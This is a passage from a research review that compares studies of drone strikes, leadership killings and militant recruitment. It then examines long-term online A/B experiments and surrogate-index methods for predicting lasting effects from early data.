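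Rigterink's preferred explanation is that a new leader has less control over the group's fighters. Leaders often want less violence than their fighters do, especially against civilians, because they know violence can reduce public support for the group. A leader restrains fighters by sending orders and punishing disobedience, but both can reveal where the leader is. A successor who has just seen a drone kill the previous leader has good reason to stay hidden and enforce less discipline.

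Several results fit this explanation. After a leader's death there were more attacks on civilians, more attacks that no group claimed, and more fighting between militants. New groups with links to the old ones also appeared. The increase was larger for al-Qaeda and the Taliban, which had strong central control to lose. Attacks on military targets and attacks that groups claimed also rose, which fits revenge or a show of strength. But those motives don't explain the new groups, and revenge attacks might have come sooner.

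Rigterink found no sign that civilian deaths provoked a backlash. If anything, strikes that killed more civilians were followed by fewer attacks, but trends in violence had already differed before those strikes, so this is weak evidence either way.

The main result depends heavily on al-Qaeda. Its core organisation carried out 30 attacks in the period, compared with 637 by its branch in Iraq and 907 by its branch in the Arabian Peninsula. Rigterink counted the branches as part of al-Qaeda because leaders in Pakistan at least tried to control them. Without most of the branches, the effect disappears. Rigterink accepts that a reader who rejects counting the branches may have to conclude that killing leaders had no effect on the number of attacks.

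Only six of the 15 deaths were in al-Qaeda. Iraq and Yemen had wars of their own, so a few surges in violence there that happened to follow a death in Pakistan could strongly influence the result. The study makes a plausible case that killing leaders can loosen control, but its estimate of how much violence this causes is fragile.

### What happens to groups over several years

Researchers who study the long-term effects of killing leaders usually ask whether the group survives, and Johnston and Sarbahi summarise their dispute. In separate 2012 studies, Patrick Johnston and Bryan Price found that groups that lost their top leaders became less lethal and ended sooner than groups that did not. Jenna Jordan argued that killing or capturing leaders is ineffective because it rarely makes a group collapse, and that it may be counterproductive against large, old or religious groups.

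These findings can both be true. In a hypothetical example, 5 in 100 groups collapse in an ordinary year, and 10 in 100 collapse in the year after losing a leader. Losing a leader has doubled the rate of collapse, yet 90 of the 100 groups survive. Johnston and Sarbahi object that Jordan selected only cases in which a group had lost a leader, so the study had no comparison group. Price's comparison has a different weakness, because governments may find it easier to kill the leaders of groups that are already failing. Johnston reduced this problem by comparing successful attempts with failed ones, as Rigterink did later.

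These differences explain only part of the dispute. Al-Qaeda is a large religious group. Jordan expects the policy to work worst against such groups, and an average across many smaller groups is least informative about them. Regan (2023), in *Analyzing the Impacts of Targeted Killing*, reviewed the research and concluded that strikes on al-Qaeda's leaders had neither caused it to decline nor reduced its attacks worldwide. Regan thinks it reasonable to believe that strikes in Pakistan helped prevent major attacks on the United States, but that stronger defences at home probably mattered more.

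A group's collapse is also a poor measure of violence. If a group of 1,000 breaks into five groups of 200, the original has collapsed, but its members may carry out as many attacks as before. Some researchers argue that a rise in attacks can be a collapsing group's last effort. Rigterink notes that the 13 groups showed no sign of collapse by 2015, when they carried out more than eight times as many attacks as in 2004.

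### Which disagreements are real

| Study | What it measured | Comparison | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnston and Sarbahi | Attacks on non-combatants in the tribal areas | Weeks with and without strikes | Same week, with checks up to five weeks | Fewer in the same week |
| Jaeger and Siddique | Taliban and al-Qaeda violence in Pakistan and Afghanistan | Violence over time after strikes | Two weeks | More, then fewer |
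| Mir and Moore | Violence in the tribal areas | Areas open and closed to drones | The whole programme | Less |
| Mahmood and Jetter | All terrorist attacks in Pakistan | Calm and windy days | One week, with checks up to about two months | More, but not when comparing days within a year |
| Saeed and Spagat | Suicide bombings in Pakistan | Weather, and before and after a base closure | One to four weeks | More |
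| Rigterink | Attacks worldwide by 13 groups | Leaders killed and leaders missed | Six to 15 months | More, if al-Qaeda's branches count |
| Johnston; Price | Groups' survival and violence | Groups that did and did not lose leaders | Years | Weaker groups that ended sooner |
| Jordan | Groups' survival | Only groups that lost leaders | Years | Collapse was rare |

Johnston and Sarbahi found fewer attacks in the first week after a strike, and Jaeger and Siddique found more, but the two results may be compatible. The seven agencies together had about six attacks a week, while the whole country averaged about 20 a week over a longer period. A strike could therefore prevent a fifth of an attack in one agency while provoking two more in distant cities. Johnston and Sarbahi looked for such spillover only within 150 kilometres.

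Mahmood and Jetter, however, report that attacks rose both in the tribal areas and in the rest of Pakistan. This contradicts Johnston and Sarbahi and Mir and Moore, who found less violence in the tribal areas. The evidence for a decrease there is stronger, since the evidence for an increase depends on using changes in wind to estimate the effect of drone strikes.

Saeed and Spagat found weak evidence that strikes that killed leaders led to more suicide bombings in Pakistan in the same week, and they say that this supports Rigterink. The two studies agree that killing leaders can backfire, but Rigterink found no clear increase in attacks in Pakistan. The extra attacks in that study were in other countries and mostly came months later.

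None of the studies of drone strikes found an early fall in attacks followed by a rise above the original level. Johnston and Sarbahi found a reduction that ended without a later increase. Rigterink found an increase, but it followed months with no clear change rather than an early fall. Regan concludes that strikes probably reduced local attacks for up to four weeks, after which violence returned to about its earlier level unless strikes continued. As with the surge in Iraq, a return to the earlier level is not evidence of blowback. A later rise above that level could still have gone unnoticed, because the study with the clearest early fall covered only the five weeks after strikes.

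### Why attacks do not measure recruitment

The number of attacks depends on how many fighters a group has and how often each one attacks. In this invented example, a group starts with 1,000 fighters.

| | Fighters | Attacks per 100 fighters a month | Attacks a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 2 | 20 |
| After a leader dies and discipline weakens | 900 | 3 | 27 |
| While drones force the group to hide | 1,200 | 1 | 12 |

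Attacks rise when the leader dies, although the group has lost 100 fighters, and fall when the group hides, although it has gained 200. If the drones then leave, the larger group could carry out 24 attacks a month, which someone tracking only attacks would not expect. A change in the number of attacks therefore doesn't prove that the number of recruits has changed in the same direction.

The same finding can support competing explanations. Mahmood and Jetter found more unclaimed attacks after strikes and suggested that people outside the militant groups might be turning to violence. Rigterink also found more unclaimed attacks, but attributed them to existing fighters whose leaders did not want to take responsibility. Mahmood and Jetter acknowledge that explanation too. A count of unclaimed attacks can't show which explanation is right, because nobody knows who carried them out.

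Mahmood and Jetter also studied public opinion and found that strikes led to angrier newspaper articles, more anti-American protests and more Google searches for terms such as "jihad". These results, like their results for attacks, depend on using wind as an instrumental variable. Even if they are correct, they may not mean that more people joined armed groups, because a person who searches for "jihad" may be a worried parent or a student, and most people who protest never join one. Johnston and Sarbahi point out that an angry person still has to weigh the risk of dying in the next strike before joining.

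Regan found general support for the claim that strikes cause resentment where they occur, but none for the claim that this resentment increases recruitment. Johnston and Sarbahi consider systematic, reliable recruitment data almost impossible to get. Researchers have therefore had to rely on other evidence, such as Shah's interviews with residents of North Waziristan about whether strikes created new militants.

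## Interviews, surveys and phone records from the affected population

In *Drone Blowback* (2018), Aqil Shah reports on interviews with 167 adults from North Waziristan, the agency with the most drone strikes. Most respondents knew or had heard of someone in their clan or village involved with the militants. No respondent thought this person had turned to militancy because a strike had killed a relative. One tribal elder had heard rumours of such cases and thought them possible, but could not name one, although he knew almost every family in his area. The full study, *Do U.S. Drone Strikes Cause Blowback?* (2018), attributes recruitment to other causes, including economic grievances, repression by the Pakistani state and militants who forced young men to join.

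The number of interviews is less of a concern than who the respondents were, what they knew and what they were willing to say. Suppose strikes had turned 200 people in a district of 500,000 into militants, and each respondent knew 1,000 residents well enough to know if strikes had led them to join. One respondent would know 0.4 such recruits on average, so a single respondent who knew of none would be weak evidence. If the 167 respondents all knew different people, they would together know about 67 recruits, and if none of them reported any, that would be strong evidence against recruitment on this scale. In reality their acquaintances overlap, so together they would know fewer.

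### Who Shah's respondents were

Butt (2019), in *Article Review 108*, describes Shah's respondents as a convenience sample, meaning people the researcher could reach rather than a random sample, from a population displaced by the fighting. Shah (2016), in *Drone Blowback in Pakistan is a Myth. Here's Why*, had acknowledged that an earlier sample of 147 was not statistically representative. According to an article by Shah in Dawn, that sample included businessmen, lawyers, reporters, party officials and maliks, the traditional tribal leaders. Many maliks had reason to favour strikes on the Taliban, who had killed hundreds of maliks and their relatives. People who had joined the militants, or whose families supported them, were probably harder to reach.

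In that earlier sample, 79 per cent endorsed drone strikes. Butt lists four polls of the wider tribal areas between 2010 and 2017, in which only 6 to 29 per cent were in favour and 59 to 76 per cent were against. Shah criticised one of these polls because many residents were displaced at the time and because people may give answers they think are acceptable. Butt replies that both objections apply to Shah's interviews too. North Waziristan may have been more favourable to drones than other tribal agencies. Even if 79 per cent of a district approves of strikes, militants can find recruits among the other 21 per cent.

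A few respondents did think that strikes led people to seek revenge. They made up less than 15 per cent of the 147, or at most 22 people, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2016) version of Shah's article.

Respondents also had reasons to be careful. Until shortly before Shah's 2018 article, the law in the tribal areas allowed the state to punish a whole tribe for one member's offence, and the army had blockaded families it suspected of sheltering foreign militants. Most respondents still admitted to knowing of someone involved. They may have been less frank about why that person joined, because saying that the Taliban forced a young man to join protects his family better than saying he wanted revenge.

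### What detained militants can reveal

Shah also used a 2017 police survey of 500 detained militants in Sindh, a province in the south of Pakistan. Asked what had finally drawn them to join, 41 per cent gave unemployment or other economic reasons, 40 per cent religious reasons and 16 per cent psychological ones. Drone strikes were not among these categories, but a man who saw the strikes as an attack on Muslims might have given a religious reason. Asked separately why they had come to see violence as justified, the detainees most often said that the West opposed Islam (41.4 per cent). They were answering the police and came from a province far from the strikes.

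The survey of detainees could not show how strikes affected the population, even if every answer was honest, because it left out people who never joined. Suppose strikes anger 20,000 of a region's 100,000 young men. Of these, 200 join the militants, and so do 400 of the other 80,000. Two-thirds of the recruits are not angry about the strikes, so a survey of detainees would make other causes look more important. Yet the angry men are twice as likely to join, at 1 per cent compared with 0.5 per cent. If anger causes the difference, it adds 100 recruits.

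Testimony from a recruit who does blame drones is equally hard to interpret. Faisal Shahzad, who tried to bomb Times Square in New York, blamed drone strikes in court, along with the American occupation of Muslim countries. Butt counts this as blowback, while Shah argues that Shahzad would probably have turned to terrorism anyway. Shahzad's testimony can't show which of them is right, because nobody can observe what he would have done without the strikes.

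Butt adds that the reaction may not have appeared yet. The CIA supported Islamist fighters in Afghanistan in the 1980s, and in Butt's view the blowback did not become visible until 2001. That is possible, but a prediction with no time limit can never be proved wrong. Testing it requires choosing an evaluation horizon and specifying how many recruits should have appeared by then.

### Interviews in Yemen

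Christopher Swift interviewed 40 men in Yemen in 2012, including tribal leaders, Islamist politicians and conservative clerics from 14 of the country's 21 provinces. According to an excerpt in Hot Air's *No, drone strikes aren't "creating terrorists"* (2012), none of the men said that American strikes caused al-Qaeda's recruitment, and only five believed that the strikes helped the group more than they hurt it. Several blamed poverty and corruption instead.

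Al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch had nevertheless tripled to 1,000 members in three years, according to Swift, as quoted in emptywheel (2012). The United States also stepped up its strikes in response to the group's advances, so the increase doesn't show that strikes attracted recruits. Swift's respondents knew the group well, and some were fighting it. But they were older men with standing in their communities, and a poor 19-year-old might have seen the strikes differently. *The Real Blowback Fallacy* (2012), a critical reply, also quotes interviewees who accepted drones only if the drones did not kill civilians.

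*Droned Out?* reached the opposite conclusion from a separate set of 63 interviews. Respondents had very negative views of drone strikes and believed that American counterterrorism policies helped to create new insurgents. Both projects recorded people's opinions about why others join, but neither counted how many did. The choice of respondents could account for much of the disagreement.

### Measuring support without asking for it

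In a war, it can be dangerous to tell an interviewer which side you support. An endorsement experiment asks people about a policy instead. Researchers describe the policy to some respondents without saying who proposed it, and tell others, chosen at random, that a particular group proposed it. If people like the policy more when they hear the group's name, the difference measures support for the group.

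Lyall, Blair and Imai (2013), in *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime*, used this method in 204 Afghan villages. Their 2011 working paper, *Support for Combattants*, explains the design. Interviewers questioned 2,754 men in five provinces where most people are Pashtun, the ethnic group that provides most of the Taliban's support. Interviews were rarely private, and on average three people were present besides the interviewer.

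The researchers found four reforms that both the Taliban and ISAF had publicly supported, including better prisons and elections for district councils. Each man heard about "a recent proposal", a proposal "by the Taliban" or a proposal "by foreign forces", and rated it on a five-point scale. These invented averages show how the comparison works:

| Who proposed the reform | Average rating (5 = strongly agree) | Difference |
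|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 3.5 | |
| The Taliban | 3.7 | +0.2 |
| Foreign forces | 3.0 | −0.5 |

Nobody can work out one man's loyalties from his answer. A man who likes the Taliban's prison proposal may just want better prisons. The researchers combined the four reforms in a statistical model in which a man's inclination to agree depends on:

β(x + s)

Here x is how much he favours reform in general, s is how much he supports the group named in the proposal, and β (beta) is how well that proposal separates people who favour reform from people who oppose it. When the interviewer names no group, s is zero. The model estimates s in standard deviations of the men's views on reform.

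Before these questions, interviewers asked whether either side had injured the respondent or his family, or damaged their property, in the past year. Of the respondents, 37 per cent reported harm by foreign forces and 33 per cent reported harm by the Taliban. Men harmed by foreign forces supported ISAF less and the Taliban more. Men harmed by the Taliban supported the Taliban slightly less, but did not support ISAF more. In the working paper, harm by ISAF moved support towards the Taliban more than harm by the Taliban moved it towards ISAF. The difference was 0.42 standard deviations (95 per cent range 0.03 to 0.81). The researchers suggest that people excuse their own group and blame outsiders.

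Compensation seemed to matter too. When ISAF had approached a family after harming it, usually to offer a payment, the harm and the approach together had close to no effect on support for either side. But ISAF had approached only 16 per cent of the people who reported harm by its forces, while the Taliban had approached over 60 per cent of those they harmed. According to the working paper, soldiers were less likely to return to hostile villages, so the families they approached may have been the easiest to win back.

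The researchers randomized only the endorsements, not the harm. A man who already disliked ISAF might have been more likely to blame it for damage from a Taliban bomb. In its own records, ISAF attributed 89 per cent of incidents that killed or wounded civilians in 2010 to the Taliban, while the men reported harm by both sides about equally. Part of this gap exists because the survey included property damage. The researchers controlled for earlier attacks near each village and for which side controlled the district, but this can't remove a personal tendency to blame one side.

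A single survey also can't show when support changed or how long the change lasted. Lyall, Zhou and Imai (2020), in *Can Economic Assistance Shape Combatant Support in Wartime?*, randomly assigned cash and job training among 2,597 young people in Kandahar. The cash did not raise incomes and produced what they call a "boom-and-bust dynamic". A survey of the recipients taken only during the boom would have missed the later fall in support.

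### Phone records after drone strikes in Yemen

Phone records can show how people reacted without relying on what they tell an interviewer. For *Estimating the Impact of Drone Strikes on Civilians Using Call Detail Records* (2025), Bertolotti, Milliff and colleagues obtained records of more than 12 billion calls and texts in Yemen between January 2010 and October 2012, from about 6 million anonymous subscribers to one phone company. Each record includes the time and the phone mast that handled the call, and the mast indicates the caller's approximate location.

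The researchers counted subscribers as exposed to a strike if they made a call within 15 miles of it around the time it happened. They estimated each person's daily travel by adding up the distances between the masts used for consecutive calls. A person who calls from home, from a market 8 kilometres away and from home again is counted as travelling 16 kilometres. The researchers compared travel before and after 74 strikes, using travel two days before each strike as the baseline. They left out 34 strikes in areas without phone coverage.

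On the day of a strike, exposed subscribers travelled 6.47 kilometres more than before, an increase of 24 per cent. Three weeks later they were still travelling 2.47 kilometres more a day. About 4,500 people, or 5.3 per cent of those exposed, left the area for at least 24 hours. Half returned within five days, but about a quarter stayed away for over a month. The measured displacement therefore depends on how long the evaluation runs, falling from about one exposed person in 20 after a day to roughly one in 80 after a month.

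A strike near the town of Ja'ar in March 2012 killed 18 al-Qaeda fighters and reportedly no civilians. *Hidden Costs of Precision*, the researchers' later summary for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, reports that calls from the area rose by 75 per cent in ten minutes, although it was after midnight. Over the next 90 minutes, the people who received those calls doubled the number of calls they made. Within a day, about one in 20 people near the strike had left.

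The Ja'ar strike caused no civilian casualties, and recruitment figures would also miss the harm it did, because a family can flee its home without anyone joining al-Qaeda. Nearly 90 per cent of the strikes in the study caused no reported civilian casualties, yet people still left their homes. Strikes that killed more civilians displaced more people, with about 41 extra long-term displacements for every ten deaths.

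The increase in travel on the day of a strike is the most reliable result, because residents could not have known when a strike would come and their travel had not changed in the preceding days. The longer absences are harder to attribute to the strikes, which peaked in 2012 during government offensives that could also have kept people away. The researchers found no overlap with al-Qaeda attacks or known American ground operations. They also examined five other violent events, including bombings, after which an average of 1.7 per cent of exposed subscribers left and nobody stayed away for more than 30 days. This comparison group is small, but it makes it less likely that the people who stayed away after drone strikes were just visitors who had gone home.

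The researchers explain the movement mainly by fear of another strike, but the records can't confirm this because they contain no conversations. Similarly, an AI system's usage logs can show that people stopped using it, but seldom why.

### Official estimates of recruitment

Governments sometimes estimate recruitment during a campaign. In January 2025, after 15 months of war in Gaza, The Jerusalem Post (2025) carried a Reuters report on US intelligence about Hamas. Two congressional sources said the group had recruited 10,000 to 15,000 members since the war began and had lost a similar number. L'Orient Today reported that Antony Blinken, then US Secretary of State, had said publicly that Hamas had recruited almost as many militants as it had lost.

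These figures are too imprecise to show whether Hamas was growing. If recruits and deaths were each between 10,000 and 15,000, there were between 0.67 and 1.5 recruits for each death. Israel's estimate of around 20,000 dead fighters would lower the ratio to between 0.5 and 0.75. American estimates gave Hamas 20,000 to 25,000 fighters before the war, so the American figures imply a total of 15,000 to 30,000 in January 2025. Using the Israeli death toll instead gives 10,000 to 20,000.

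Outsiders can't check the estimates, because the sources were anonymous and the report did not explain the agencies' methods. The officials who discussed the estimates also had positions to defend. Blinken was arguing that Israel could not defeat Hamas without a plan for governing Gaza. Israel's ambassador to the United Nations accepted that Hamas was recruiting young people but said it could not arm or train them. The American sources agreed that many recruits were untrained and did only simple security work. Hamas therefore becomes weaker when a new recruit replaces a dead commander, even though its number of members stays the same.

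Even an exact count would not measure blowback, because the estimates for Hamas include everyone who joined for any reason, while r in the stock model includes only recruits who join because of the killings. Blinken (2025) blamed the group's return to northern Gaza on the lack of anyone else to take over when Israeli troops withdrew. If he is right, a different plan for governing the area might have reduced recruitment even with the same number of deaths.

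### Comparing this evidence with the attack data

In Afghanistan, Condra and colleagues found that violence rose in the months after international forces harmed civilians, and a survey by Lyall, Blair and Imai found more support for the Taliban among men those forces had harmed. Greater support could explain the later violence, although neither study recorded anyone joining the insurgency. The survey covered every kind of harm by foreign troops, including damaged property, so it doesn't show that a precise drone strike would have the same effect.

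The findings from Pakistan seem to conflict. Saeed and Spagat attributed over a quarter of suicide bombings to drone strikes, while Shah's respondents knew of nobody who had joined a militant group because a strike killed a relative. Both could be right if militant groups responded to strikes by sending existing members, which would also explain how bombings could increase within four weeks. Recruits might also have come from places where Shah did not interview anyone, or have been angry about strikes that did not harm their own families.

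Findings also conflict on the effects of harm by insurgents. In Iraq, residents gave Coalition forces more tips after insurgents killed civilians, but in Afghanistan, men harmed by the Taliban did not support ISAF more. The two populations may have differed, or people may inform on a bomb-maker while still wanting foreign troops to leave. If the second explanation is right, tips, which Kilcullen treats as one indicator of confidence in the government and its allies, can rise without support for them rising.

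None of these studies followed the same people from before a strike until some of them joined an armed group. Researchers would need such data, and a comparison group unaffected by any strike, to measure how many recruits the strikes produced.

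## Long experiments on online platforms, and predicting them from short ones

Online platforms can follow the same people for months or years and compare them with an unaffected group, which the studies of recruitment did not do. In an A/B test, a platform randomly chooses which users get a change, such as a new way of ranking videos, and compares them with users who don't. A holdout is a randomly chosen group that doesn't get a change for a long time, so that the platform can measure the change's lasting effect. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis used a holdout at Facebook to study advertising over nine years.

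Few tests last nearly that long. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Platforms with more than ten million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and a typical one lasts between three days and three months. Companies care more about results over a quarter or a year. For example, they might want to know how a new ranking algorithm will affect the number of daily users in six months, but have only a week of data on clicks, likes and return visits.

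### How often early results reverse

The workshop participants largely agreed that sign reversals are rare. They also thought that published research makes reversals look more common than they are, because reversals are more interesting to report. Researchers at Microsoft wrote in 2012 that they could not find an experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. This strict definition of a reversal excludes a clear early gain followed by a loss too small to be significant.

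The most detailed figures come from Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues re-examined 200 tests of personalisation algorithms, covering 1,098 variants. They used the first 14 days of each test to predict a variant's average effect over 63 days, then checked whether the prediction led to the same conclusion as the 63-day result. It did about 95 per cent of the time. Relying on the predictions would never have led Netflix to launch a variant that was significantly harmful over the 63 days.

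Agreement was easy because most variants made no clear difference. About 79 per cent had no significant effect over 63 days, so an analyst who always guessed "no effect" would have been right that often. Only 65 per cent of the variants that proved significantly better were predicted to be so. The published percentages are also slightly inconsistent. The predictions were significant for about 13.5 per cent of variants and the 63-day results for about 21 per cent, so the two must have disagreed for at least 7.5 per cent. The finding that there were no harmful launches is based on at most 148 recommendations, which is 13.5 per cent of the 1,098 variants.

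The 63-day average also includes the 14 days that Zhang and colleagues used to predict it. Suppose a change adds four minutes of viewing a day for two weeks, then takes away one minute a day for the next seven weeks. The 63-day average is (4 × 14 − 1 × 49)/63, a gain of 0.11 minutes a day, so this would not have counted as a reversal in the Netflix study, although the effect reversed on day 15.

Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need 53 per cent more two-week tests to make up for the improvements it missed, and that shorter tests would free enough capacity to run up to four times as many. That trade-off works well for a company choosing among hundreds of small improvements. It is less reassuring for an institution that makes one large decision, because it can't offset a mistake with gains from many other decisions.

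Sigerson and colleagues list three situations in which reversals are more common: changes to the quality or relevance of content, games that charge players so aggressively that they leave, and some pricing tests. Most of the public examples concern content quality. Several also appear in an earlier workshop report by Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*.

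| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook switched off several quality filters for a random group of users | Posts viewed up by about 0.4% after one month | Less activity overall after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down by 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time recovered and rose above the holdout's after three months |
| Facebook sent people only the most relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |

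The Facebook filters that mattered most were those against clickbait and pages that exist mainly to show advertisements. Plausibly, people clicked on this material at first and gradually learned that it disappointed them. If so, the fall was a delayed reaction that a two-month test could easily have missed. But the evidence is second-hand. Cunningham and colleagues took the one-month figure from a leaked company document and the two-year result from a book, and they don't say how large the later fall was. The YouTube figures come from an employee's account in another book.

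In an experiment at Bing, researchers deliberately made search results worse. At first, users put more effort into refining their queries, so they would have looked more active to anyone who counted only queries. They then gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

Google found a similar pattern with advertisements. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes "ads blindness", in which people become less inclined to interact with the ads on a results page. Showing more ads raises revenue at first, but people then look at and click on ads less, and use the site less. According to *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), a blog post about this research, Google responded by halving advertising on mobile devices.

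Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how often sign reversals occur across platforms. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce, partly because long experiments are expensive and companies reserve them for their most important changes. The experts' agreement is still informative because they have seen many results their companies never published.

### Effects that grow or fade

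An early result can have the right sign but be badly wrong about size. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) varied the number of ads that almost 35 million listeners heard on Pandora, an internet radio service, for 21 months. The heaviest of the nine levels had more than twice as many ads as the lightest. More ads led people to listen less, and the long-run response was three times as large as a month-long experiment would have shown. Sigerson and colleagues note that the effects after a year could be more than double those after two months.

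Different outcomes can need different evaluation horizons, even for the same people. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users. The effect of ads on listening took more than a year to settle, while the effect on paid subscriptions took less than six months.

Some effects grow quickly at first and then level off. A simple formula for this is:

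effect on day t = final effect × (1 − 2^(−t/h))

Here h is the half-life, the number of days until the effect reaches half its final size. The workshop participants estimated it at about a month for the effect of ranking changes on the number of daily social media users. With h = 30, the effect has reached 15 per cent of its final size after a week, 28 per cent after two weeks and 77 per cent after 63 days. A change that will eventually drive away 1 per cent of daily users has driven away only 0.15 per cent after a week-long test. If the test is too small to detect that loss, the company will conclude that the change is harmless.

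Other effects, called novelty effects, shrink as people get used to a change. When Pinterest added notification badges to its app, daily users rose by 7 per cent, but the gain later fell to 2.5 per cent. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) describes a 20-week experiment on 3.6 million users of the Chinese app WeChat that tested adding a panel of popular topics to the search page. The panel's effect declined over the period, and a forecasting method that failed to capture the decline consistently overestimated the later effect. The workshop participants agreed that novelty effects are common but disagreed about how often they change a decision. One platform discards the first few days of data.

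After a platform stops a change, the effects may fade quickly or last for weeks. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) reports an experiment on Spotify that had large effects on which podcasts people followed, but these shrank quickly once it ended. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a week-long campaign on a short-video platform. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform promoted videos in which celebrities urged viewers to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent among the users who could receive them, and some of the increase in use lasted for weeks after the campaign.

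Luo and colleagues attribute this to the recommendation algorithm, which had been showing some users fewer celebrity videos than they wanted. When these users responded to the sleep reminders, the algorithm treated their responses as a sign of interest and recommended more celebrity videos, even after the reminders stopped. The later effect therefore came partly from a change in the software. An evaluator who assumed the software had stayed the same might have attributed the whole effect to habit.

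### The surrogate index

Companies and governments often can't wait for a long experiment to finish. They can instead use a surrogate, an early measurement that stands in for a later outcome. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine several surrogates into one prediction.

Their method uses two sets of data. The experiment records who received a treatment and what their early results were, but it is too recent to include the long-term outcome. A second, observational dataset records the early results and long-term outcomes of other people, but not who had the treatment. The analyst uses the observational data to calculate:

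μ(s, x) = average of Y among people with S = s and X = x

Y is the long-term outcome, S is the set of surrogates, and X is what the analyst knows about people from before the treatment, such as their age. The function μ (mu) is the surrogate index. The analyst works out its value for each person in the experiment and compares the two groups:

predicted effect = average μ(S, X) with the treatment − average μ(S, X) without it

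Suppose each extra hour of listening in the first two weeks is associated, in the observational data, with ten extra hours over the year. If a change to the app adds 0.2 hours in the first two weeks, its predicted effect is two extra hours over the year.

The prediction is correct on average if three assumptions hold. In the table, W is whether a person received the treatment, P is which dataset the person belongs to, and ⊥ means "is statistically independent of". Y(1) and Y(0) are a person's long-term outcomes with and without the treatment, and S(1) and S(0) are the corresponding early results.

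| Assumption | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfoundedness | W ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)) given X, in the experiment | Among people with the same background, who gets the treatment is as good as random |
| Surrogacy | W ⊥ Y given S and X, in the experiment | For people with the same background and early results, knowing who had the treatment doesn't help to predict the long-term outcome |
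| Comparability | P ⊥ Y given S and X | People with the same background and early results have the same range of long-term outcomes in both datasets |

Random assignment guarantees unconfoundedness. Neither dataset records both the treatment and the long-term outcome for the same person, so surrogacy can't be tested with them.

Athey and colleagues illustrate the danger with clicks on advertisements. Suppose that in past campaigns with informative ads, every 100 extra clicks came with five extra purchases (the numbers are invented). A new clickbait ad attracts 1,000 extra clicks, so the index predicts 50 extra purchases. But the people who click aren't interested in the product, and none of them buy it. Adding a second surrogate, the time people spend on the seller's website, would probably reduce the error.

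Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California. In Riverside, officials randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a comparison group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set this result aside and tried to predict it from the early results in Riverside. They used data on 13,725 people in three other parts of California to relate early results to later ones.

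| Quarters of early data | Effect on employment so far, percentage points | Nine-year effect predicted by the surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

After six quarters, an evaluator who assumed that the early effect would last would have predicted 11.7 points, almost twice the true figure. The surrogate index gave 6.1 points. It did well because the other three places showed how much early employment usually carries over into later years.

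Six quarters of data were enough for an accurate prediction, but an evaluator in the 1980s could not have known that. With only three quarters, the index was a third too low. Because the nine-year results exist, Athey and colleagues could also check the assumptions directly. With six quarters of data, surrogacy passed the test but comparability failed, because people in Riverside had employment rates about 1.1 points lower than people elsewhere with the same background and early results. The prediction was accurate anyway, perhaps because this difference was small.

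They then calculated the range of possible nine-year effects after dropping one assumption at a time. Without surrogacy, the range was −18.6 to +12.4 points. Without comparability, it was −7.6 to +19.4. So even the sign of the predicted effect depends on assumptions about how people behave after the early data end.

### Testing the method on other data

*Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) used data from 196 experiments, provided by the delivery company DoorDash, to predict each experiment's effect on day 55 from its first 20 days. If surrogacy and comparability both held, and early and late results were linearly related, one rule should have predicted both the treatment effects and the ordinary level of each outcome. The two followed clearly different rules (p = 0.000023).

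Hartog and colleagues propose learning from past experiments instead of past customers. Their method finds the past experiments whose effects in the first 20 days most resemble those of the new one, and bases its forecast on how those effects later changed. If they usually faded by half, the forecast will include that fading. But a company needs many long experiments to do this, and most have few. Workshop participants also warned that lessons from one type of change may not carry over to another, for example from notifications to rankings.

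Chance can make such forecasts look better than they are. Suppose a change has no effect, but random assignment puts slightly more heavy users in the treatment group. That group will be more active in both the first week and the eighth. Across many such experiments, early measured effects will predict later ones even though every true effect is zero. Sigerson and colleagues describe a way to correct for this by randomly splitting each experiment's users into two halves, then measuring the early effect in one half and the later effect in the other. Zhang and colleagues compared early and late results for the same users, so this kind of chance imbalance may explain some of the agreement at Netflix.

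Netflix has also used 123 past tests to compare whole rules for deciding what to launch, as *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes. As a result, the company adopted a new early metric, which it has computed for 257 tests.

Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, compared seven methods in simulations of eleven situations, including some in which the surrogates carried only part of the effect. The surrogate index gave very precise estimates when surrogacy held, but when it didn't, the estimates were still precise but wrong. In data from an email-marketing experiment on 64,000 customers, the index's 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value about 7 times in 100, instead of the expected 95.

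Chen also tried a warning test, which compares the surrogate index with a more cautious estimate. It detected the problem in only 11 per cent of attempts on the email data, though it did detect a similar problem in a dataset of 14 million users. Even with more data, the test can still fail, because confidence intervals narrow as a dataset grows. A smaller error is then enough for them to exclude the true value, and the test misses some of these smaller errors.

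Chen recommends the more cautious method, which uses the known long-term outcomes of some participants to correct the predictions for the rest. This works if those participants are a random sample, but in practice they are usually the ones who joined the experiment first. If the effect shifts while people are still joining, perhaps because earlier participants have told later ones about the change being tested, the correction will be wrong too.

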